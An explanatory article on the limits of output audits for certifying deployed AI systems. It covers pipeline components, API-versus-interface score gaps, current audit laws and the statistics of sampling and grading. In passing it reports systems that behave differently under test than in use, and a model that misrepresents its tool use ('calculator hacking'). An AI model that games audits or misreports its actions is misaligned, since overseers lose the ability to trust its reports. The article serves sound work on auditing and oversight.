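# Can audits of an AI system's outputs certify what the deployed system delivers?

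## What an output audit is and what a deployed AI system contains

An output audit assesses an AI system by sending it inputs and judging only what comes back. Suppose a bank hires an auditor to check the mortgage advice given by its website chatbot. The auditor writes a script that sends 3,000 questions, finds the answers accurate and suitably cautious, and approves the chatbot. A customer then uses the bank's phone app to ask what happens after a missed payment. The model produces the same four paragraphs that the auditor approved, but the app cuts long answers to fit the screen and removes the paragraph about asking for a payment break. The auditor marked the model's answers correctly but never saw the shortened version that the customer received.

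Much the same thing happened in the spring of 2026 to users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused a month of complaints: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that threw away the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the hidden instructions that limited the length of answers. All three were in the software around the model. They did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers and many auditors reach its models, so an auditor who tested there would probably have found nothing wrong.

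Here, the model is the trained network alone, and its weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it computes. The deployed system is the model together with every component between the user's input and what the user receives. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools, interface) and C is the context of use. They imagine two medical advice systems with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies, and withholds any recommendation until it has that information. Testing M alone cannot distinguish the systems,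 because M is the same in both.

### One request, step by step

When the bank customer types a question, the app adds material that the customer does not see: account details, perhaps earlier conversations, and sometimes a label that places the account in one arm of a trial of new features. The bank's software then adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions to the model. A few words in this prompt can affect how well the model performs. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, included one on which scores fell by 3%. Next, in a step called retrieval, the system searches a store of documents, such as the bank's mortgage terms, and pastes the passages it finds into the input. If the store holds last year's terms,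 the model's answer will be outdated even though it matches those passages.

A provider may run several models on many servers, and a router chooses which model and server receive the assembled input. OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models that reason at greater length, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot test this at scale with a program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

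The model itself only computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, using the input and its weights. Another component selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Selection usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers even when nothing in the system has changed. Selection can also go wrong when the weights are correct. One of the bugs that InfoQ describes was in the step that shortlists the most likely tokens, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

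An output filter may block or replace the finished text. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service applies such a filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Customers of the two services can therefore get different behaviour under the same model name.

The next component is the decoder, which here means the part that turns the model's output into the text, image, decision or action that the user receives. (Engineers also use "decoding" to mean selecting tokens, which is a different step.) In a chatbot, the decoder may only convert formatting marks. In a system that screens job applicants, it may turn a score of 0.62 into a rejection, and in an assistant with access to a bank account, it turns a line of structured text into a transfer. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI services as companies buy them, counts the parser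 that reads such instructions among the parts that can change what the same weights appear able to do. Finally, the app displays the result and, in the bank's case, trims it.

### Where an auditor can read the output

The place in this chain at which an auditor reads outputs is the sampling point. There are four usual candidates.

| Sampling point | What the auditor reads | What can still differ for a customer |
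|---|---|---|
| Inside the server, before token selection | Probabilities for the next token | Everything from token selection onwards |
| The provider's API | The text of the answer | The product's own system prompt, retrieval, filters, decoder and display |
| The app or website, through a test account | The delivered output for that account | Other accounts, other settings, later dates |
| An audit interface, a separate channel that the provider sets up for auditors | Whatever the provider connects to it | Whatever the provider leaves out |

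Only the app or website shows the auditor what a customer would receive, but it is also the slowest place to work. Researchers who audit health advice often paste questions into a chatbot by hand. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that this mirrors what consumers do but is hard to scale. So auditors tend to use the API and assume that the app or website would give the same answers.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API and once through the chat website, within seconds of each other. The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is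 telling the story, where a higher score means less flattery, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% on the website. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better on the website. The researchers then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API, using leaked or published system prompts and different settings, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. They could not confirm that the API and the website used the same version of each model. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in models, which would be just as much of a problem for someone relying on a certificate.

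The direction of the gap also varies. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often, but ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. However, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) also found gaps in both directions when testing how strongly chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. An auditor therefore cannot estimate the product's behavior by applying a fixed correction to API results.

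### Four grounds for a certificate

An output audit uses black-box access, meaning the auditor can only query the system and see its answers. The evidence is a set of inputs and outputs with the auditor's judgement of each. For example, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used 248,400 calls to have language models decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in every run, a finding that required no access to the models' internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true of the endpoint the auditor queried, on the day of the query, but measurements by Wang and colleagues show that the results may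 establish little about what is nominally the same model reached by another route.

Pipeline inspection means examining the code, configuration, logs and records behind a deployed system and questioning the staff who run it. An inspector might find the lines of code that trim long answers in the bank's app, or a dated log entry showing which system prompt was live on a given afternoon. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, outside-the-box access, which also covers documents and data from training.

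Weight access, or white-box access, is permission to run, probe or modify the model itself and to read its internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that it lets auditors mount stronger attacks on the model and study more closely how the model reaches its answers. It also lets auditors fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short period of further training. A typical piece of evidence would be a fine-tuning run that brings out an ability that ordinary questions had not revealed.

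Compute attestation is signed or mathematical evidence of which program and which weights ran on given hardware. For example, a chip might sign a record that identifies the weights by their hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anything in the weights file changes. The hosting company Replicate already offers a related but weaker check by identifying each version of a model by a hash, so that an evaluator can later confirm that the served version is bit-for-bit the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the 15 other providers and hosts they examined. Replicate's customers still have to trust the company that the file with that hash is the one answering them, whereas attestation aims to provide evidence of this from the hardware.

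In the formula, weight access gives evidence about M, and pipeline inspection mainly about S. Attestation can tie a particular M, and perhaps some of the software in S, to a particular machine. Only the output audit examines behaviour directly, though at one sampling point and over one period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. An auditor using any of these methods can make this error. For example, complete knowledge of the weights in the bank's chatbot would not reveal that the app trims answers.

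### Four ways in which tested and delivered behaviour can differ

A provider can cause any of the following on purpose, but each also happens by accident or through ordinary product decisions. A gap between the audit and the product therefore doesn't prove fraud, and it can occur even when the provider is honest.

1. A later component changes the output. Whatever lies beyond the sampling point can alter what the auditor approved, as the trimming did in the bank's app. Often the purpose is good; Azure's filter is there to catch harmful text. An auditor who enters through the API also bypasses the product's own system prompt and retrieval, with much the same result.

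2. The system treats auditors differently from customers. Carmakers did this deliberately in emissions tests, but test traffic can differ from ordinary traffic without anyone's planning it. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour, and a script that fires off 3,000 questions in a row never leaves one idle. Anthropic's own staff struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display of the model's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

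3. Another model answers. A router may send a customer's distressed message to a different model from the one that handled the auditor's calm one. Hosts also store weights at reduced numerical precision to save memory and money, which means that the numbers doing the work are no longer quite those the developer released. Abraham and Bucknall found that the host Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact number format and discloses this, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it does not disclose.

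4. The system changes after the audit. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" so that its customers' software would go on working, and moved it through ten documented releases in 19 months. Changes outside the model can be just as abrupt. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began to produce Nazi references, and its developers blamed an update to upstream code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Slower movement is harder to notice. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one still answered under its old name and by the same route a year later, and its preference for elite graduates had shrunk by about a fifth.

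These differences can overlap, which makes the symptoms hard to interpret. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that auditors can miss interactions between components, whether they test the components separately or only the whole application. The caching bug came from such an interaction, between Claude Code's handling of past conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning. It got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests. Anthropic's three changes also affected different shares of users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Even with access to its own code and logs, the company needed more than a week to find the cause of the caching bug.

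## What a compliance certificate asserts and what current rules require

A compliance certificate is a signed statement that something meets a requirement. A complete certificate states what the auditor examined, which property it has, under what conditions and for how long it has that property, how confident the auditor is, and who may rely on the result. If the certificate omits any of these, readers make their own assumptions, usually in the company's favour.

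### The parts of a certificate

A compliance certificate may cover a model, a deployed system or a company. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check the books of large companies. The comparison suits an audit of a company's safety procedures. It also shows the limit of such an audit, since an accountant who signs a firm's accounts makes no claim about whether its products work.

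The certified property has to be narrower than "safe" if two auditors are to check it and agree. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that tests that measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. A system can also have the certified property and still serve people badly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), recounts that American Airlines shared its booking program with other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. An auditor who checked only the times and fares might have found no errors.

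The conditions include the questions, the settings and the sampling point, such as the API or the website. Scores from those two can differ widely, so a certificate that omits the sampling point could be true of only one of them. The period matters because an auditor observes a system for a few days or weeks, and any later expiry date adds a prediction that nothing important will change in the meantime. Confidence covers both the chance of an unrepresentative sample and the chance that somebody deceived the auditor. An assurance level expresses that confidence formally.

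Finally, someone relies on the certificate, and a lot of money can depend on who that is. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) would have made courts presume that a developer sued over injury or property damage had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified the model or application by the time of the injury. The injured person could still have shown otherwise. Legislators dropped this provision, and by June 2026 the bill instead required a notice that publishing a standard did not amount to the state's endorsement of any AI system.

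### From "this model passed" to "this service is safe"

Suppose the developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot hires its own auditor. The auditor reports that between 2 and 6 March she sent 1,000 personal finance questions to version 4 of the model through the developer's API, with no system prompt. She also reports that two reviewers found no harmful advice in 968 of the answers. This statement is careful and includes most of the parts it needs.

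The developer then announces that version 4 "passed an independent safety audit", omitting the conditions and the 32 bad answers. The bank tells its board that the chatbot "runs on an independently audited model", which is still true. The marketing department shortens this to "independently audited for safety" for the app store, which changes the subject from the model to the service. A customer who reads the line in November assumes that somebody has checked the app on her phone. By then the bank has added retrieval and its own system prompt, and the developer has moved it to version 5. In the formula from the previous section, evidence about M has become a claim about B without anyone having to lie.

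### What current rules make an assessor examine

A rule can prevent this slide by requiring the assessor to link the audited system to the one customers use, but few current rules do.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an outside assessor examines | Must the assessor tie the audited system to the served one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | Unprocessed model outputs, plus records and policies | No, not in the output tests |
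| New York City, Local Law 144 | City began enforcement in July 2023 | Selection rates for groups of job applicants | No, but the data usually come from real use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | The company's compliance with its safety duties | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No compulsory audit | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No compulsory audit; the laws regulate auditors | No |
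| New York State, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No compulsory audit | No |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | A bill | The largest companies' models, if it passes | No duty yet |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | First due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | Documents and management; the trained model as a last resort | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | A general-purpose model, by API or other means | No |
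| White House accord | Voluntary | Unspecified | No |

### Tests of outputs

China has the most detailed output test, set out in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

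The assessor starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert state power to defamation and disclosure of trade secrets. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. The assessor also uses keyword lists and classification models to check the answers to a draw of at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate test measures refusals, using at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

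The pass rate is an average over different risks. The bank needs only 20 questions on defamation, so a random draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten. A model could defame somebody in all ten answers, and its pass rate would fall by one percentage point. "Passed" therefore means that the overall rate was high enough, and a model can pass despite a serious weakness on any one of the less-tested risks.

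The standard's title refers to services, but its 90% rule applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as original content that comes directly from the model without further processing. Assessors therefore sample the output before it reaches any output filter or decoder. A service could fail because of bad answers that its filter keeps from users, or pass even though its app garbles good answers. Yet the same document has assessors type questions into the service's own interface to check how it handles intellectual property, so the choice of raw output for the main safety test was evidently deliberate.

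Parts of the standard go beyond outputs. Assessors read training records, security audits and monitoring logs, and the provider must organise an in-house safety assessment after every important update to the model. This partly addresses changes after the audit, but the provider does the reassessment, and the rule doesn't cover updates to the software around the model. The output tests also don't check that the model answering the assessor is also answering the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given how fast Chinese companies revise their models.

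New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the employer publishes the ratios, and applicants, lawyers and regulators can judge them for themselves.

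These figures normally come from historical data on the tool's use with real applicants, so they reflect the software in use at the time. But an employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, and an auditor with too little historical data may use test data instead. The employer must publish the date it began using the tool, but no one has to confirm that the current version produced the ratios.

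### Audits of the company

American state laws on the most powerful AI models mostly concern what the developer does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the laws of California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, as requiring developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Illinois adds independent verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) likewise singles out the annual outside audit as the requirement that goes beyond California's and New York's laws.

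The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million and whose models were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Section 10 requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. From 1 January 2028, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10.

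The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report covers most of the six parts, but its subject is the company and the property is compliance with Section 10. It need not include a level of confidence or the name or version of any model.

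Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. An auditor could argue that the necessary materials include records of which model was running on a given day, but Section 10 does not require the auditor to ask for those records or to check that the model in the company's risk assessments is the one its customers use.

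The closest thing to such a link is a requirement that developers publish a new transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. The Illinois General Assembly left each developer to describe in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company whose criteria cover only the weights could change a product's system prompt, router and output filter and still receive a clean audit.

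This isn't necessarily a flaw in a law about catastrophe. Section 10 also covers the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company, and testing a public chatbot would reveal little about those. But the auditor's signature is not a verdict on the chatbot.

California began with a disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to check the claims. The arrangement does not include a compulsory outside audit. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that several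 bills had proposed an independent audit requirement but California had enacted none of them.

Two laws followed on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements", which could mislead, because the duties fall on a state agency and on auditors. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they examine and must give each one a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The date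 helps later readers, but the signature cannot show which system was running on that date.

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 went further than the final law. It would have set up a state commission to write standards for AI systems "in operation", including whether a system had kept its risk at an appropriate level and needed continued monitoring. Audits against those standards would have come close to assessing the deployed system. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that help the agency identify standards, so how closely a California audit must follow the deployed system depends largely on work still to be done. Virginia is at an earlier stage, as its legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

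New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's pattern of assessment and disclosure and does not require an annual outside audit. There is therefore no audited system to match to the deployed one, but the company's published assessments may still describe something other than what its customers use.

The only federal measure so far is a proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. Anthropic has proposed its own scheme, which the Californian committee's analysis describes. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted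 risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review that could disagree with the company's conclusions. Access to those models would help an evaluator judge what the technology can do, but it would not by itself establish which model answers the bank's customers.

A federal law could also change what developers must do in Illinois. The state's Act lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal rule instead, provided that rule requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits. The comparison concerns risk assessment and incident reporting, so a federal audit could qualify without examining the deployed system.

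### Deeper access under EU law

Annex VII of the EU's AI Act sets out an assessment procedure for certain high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones such as face recognition. A notified body (an assessor approved by a member state) examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying compliance and made a reasoned request.

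The resulting certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system and any conditions on its validity. The provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body must assess them. This comes closest of the rules in the table to tying the certificate to the product in use. But it depends on the provider to recognise and report relevant changes, which can be hard even for an honest company, as with the caching bug in Claude Code. The procedure was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

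Article 92 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The evaluation does not produce a certificate. The article also does not require proof that the model the Commission tests through an API is the one that serves the public, although investigators with the source code would be in a better position to find out.

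### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

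The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

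The deadlines come in a slightly odd order, since a company can meet all of them by hiring an auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor might check. The audit itself has no completion date. The listed commitment is only to hire an auditor, so a company could fulfill it by signing a contract on December 31. It doesn't specify whether the auditor will examine models, products or company procedures, what access the company will provide, or who will see the report. It also doesn't require the company to connect what the auditor examines to what customers receive.

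## What a sample of outputs can show when the provider is honest

Output testing works best when the provider is honest, the system does not change and the auditor reads what customers receive. Suppose all three conditions hold at the bank. Its auditor randomly samples 3,000 questions that customers typed into the app last month. She sends them through the app from test accounts that the bank treats like any others, reads the answers on the screen and finds none that are harmful.

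### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure in which a starting presumption stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The paper expresses the rule as a function g, and a system f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. If the bank may give harmful answers to at most 0.1% of questions, g(f) is the true failure rate minus 0.1%. The auditor sees only a sample, so she can't know the true rate and has to decide what to presume.

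The auditor's starting presumption decides who bears the burden of proof. If she presumes compliance, she has to show that the rate of non-compliant answers is above 0.1%. This is almost impossible when the bank hands over only 50 answers, so the bank benefits from disclosing little. If she presumes non-compliance, the bank has to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and 50 compliant answers are too few to show this.

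New York City's rules on hiring tools call for "statistically significant" bias audits but do not specify which presumption the auditor should start from. A statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. An auditor who presumes that a hiring tool is fair can therefore never report a statistically significant finding that it is fair, however much data the employer provides.

An auditor who certifies a system is claiming that it complies, so she should start by presuming that it doesn't. She can err by certifying a system that doesn't comply or by refusing one that does. Auditors commonly limit the chance of the first error to 5%. The chance of the second then depends on the size of the sample and on how good the system really is.

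### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent answers. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The auditor wants the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

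For 3,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.1%. If the app handles a million conversations a day, with one answer in each, this sample is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 harmful answers a day. The 95% confidence level means that an auditor who used this method on many systems would set the limit too low for at most 5% of them.

For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, so the auditor would need 4,600 clean answers to reach 0.1%. A single harmful answer in 3,000 would raise the 95% limit to about 0.16%. If she finds more failures, she can report a range. The model developer's auditor found 32 bad answers in 1,000, which would put the true rate between about 2.3% and 4.5%.

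Insisting on a clean sample also makes the second kind of error common. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of what the rule allows, has about a 45% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in a sample of 3,000. The bank might reasonably ask for another test, but retesting weakens the guarantee. A chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample on one attempt and a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample over ten attempts. A certificate should therefore state the number of attempts.

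Some real failure rates are well below 0.1%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an AI grader to measure misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 responses, they found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content and 3.7 with disallowed content about self-harm. A random sample of 3,000 responses would contain about three with disallowed sexual content, but about 90% of such samples would contain no disallowed content about self-harm. An auditor would need to sample about 81,000 responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the self-harm failures.

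OpenAI can work on that scale. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) put the limit for 100,000 samples at roughly 0.003%, which is again 3/n. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 samples to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, but their limit was also about 0.003%, nearly seven times 3/n. Theirs was higher because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

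### Questions that resemble real use

The 3/n limit applies only to the population from which the auditor drew her questions. Under China's standard, assessors draw at random from a bank of test questions, so their results describe that bank. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain. Either figure describes what customers experience only if the test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

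Auditors often choose difficult questions, which is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often they happen. Williams and colleagues compared a random sample of real conversations with a set of difficult prompts. For the random sample, they took conversations with an older model, removed the last answer, had a newer model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour. The difficult prompts were ones OpenAI had selected because earlier models had handled them badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7.

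Even a random sample of real conversations can mislead. Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live one. A sample may also be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour a few months later. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

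Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But for six kinds of failure linked to agents, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat may be good enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot's failures are common or rare, but it is too imprecise to verify a limit of 0.1%.

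### Independence and random variation

The derivation multiplies the chances of n separate answers, so the answers must be independent. An auditor could collect 3,000 answers by asking 100 questions 30 times each. If each question either always fails or never does, she has only 100 independent trials, and her limit is 3%. Rewording the same 100 questions would help little. Sending all the questions within one hour is also risky, since a fault on some servers may come and go.

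Because token selection involves chance, one harmless answer is weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With ordinary random selection and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the classification of the answer changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance.

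The 3/n limit still holds if the auditor asks each randomly drawn question once, with the product's own settings. The failure rate p then reflects randomness in both the questions and the answers. But to certify that the chatbot handles a particular question safely, she would have to ask that question many times, and 3/n would apply to that question alone.

Repeated answers can also help an auditor estimate the risk from questions she hasn't asked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each question's probability of producing harmful information, then extrapolates from the pattern among the riskiest questions to a larger number of questions. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for a developer deciding what to fix, but a certificate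 would need a more precise estimate. Other methods, such as those in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reduce the number of answers needed by using the model's internals or related versions of the model.

### Errors in grading

Auditors also have to recognise harmful answers, and with thousands to read, they often give the job to another language model. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared such graders with human labels on 1,250 responses, each judged for four kinds of harm. A grader built on GPT-5 was 93% accurate but caught only 48% of the harmful cases. Harmful cases were so rare that a grader that passed everything would have been 97% accurate.

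The effect on a measured failure rate follows from a formula in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Rewritten for failures, it is:

flagged share = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Here r is the true failure rate, s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and c is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Hu and colleagues' results imply that s is about 0.48 and c about 0.95. At those rates, a grader would flag about 144 of the bank's 3,000 answers if none were harmful and about 145 if 0.1% were harmful, so the auditor could not use the total to tell the two cases apart.

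She could have people reread every flagged answer, which would remove the false alarms but not find the harmful answers the grader missed. If the grader catches 48% of harmful answers and the rereading confirms none, the limit roughly doubles to 0.2%, or about 2,000 harmful answers a day. She could instead measure the grader's errors on a set of answers that people have labelled, then correct the total, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. But when harmful answers are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can exceed the rate of harmful answers.

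A correction may not carry over from one model to another either. Fiedler rates graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI graders are generally bad at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, where the bank operates, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

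### Failures confined to rare questions

Suppose one question in 10,000 is about switching to interest-only payments, and the chatbot always gives harmful advice on this subject. The auditor's 3,000 questions have a 74% chance of including none about it. The overall failure rate is 0.01%, so a certificate with a limit of 0.1% would be correct, yet every customer who asks about switching would get harmful advice.

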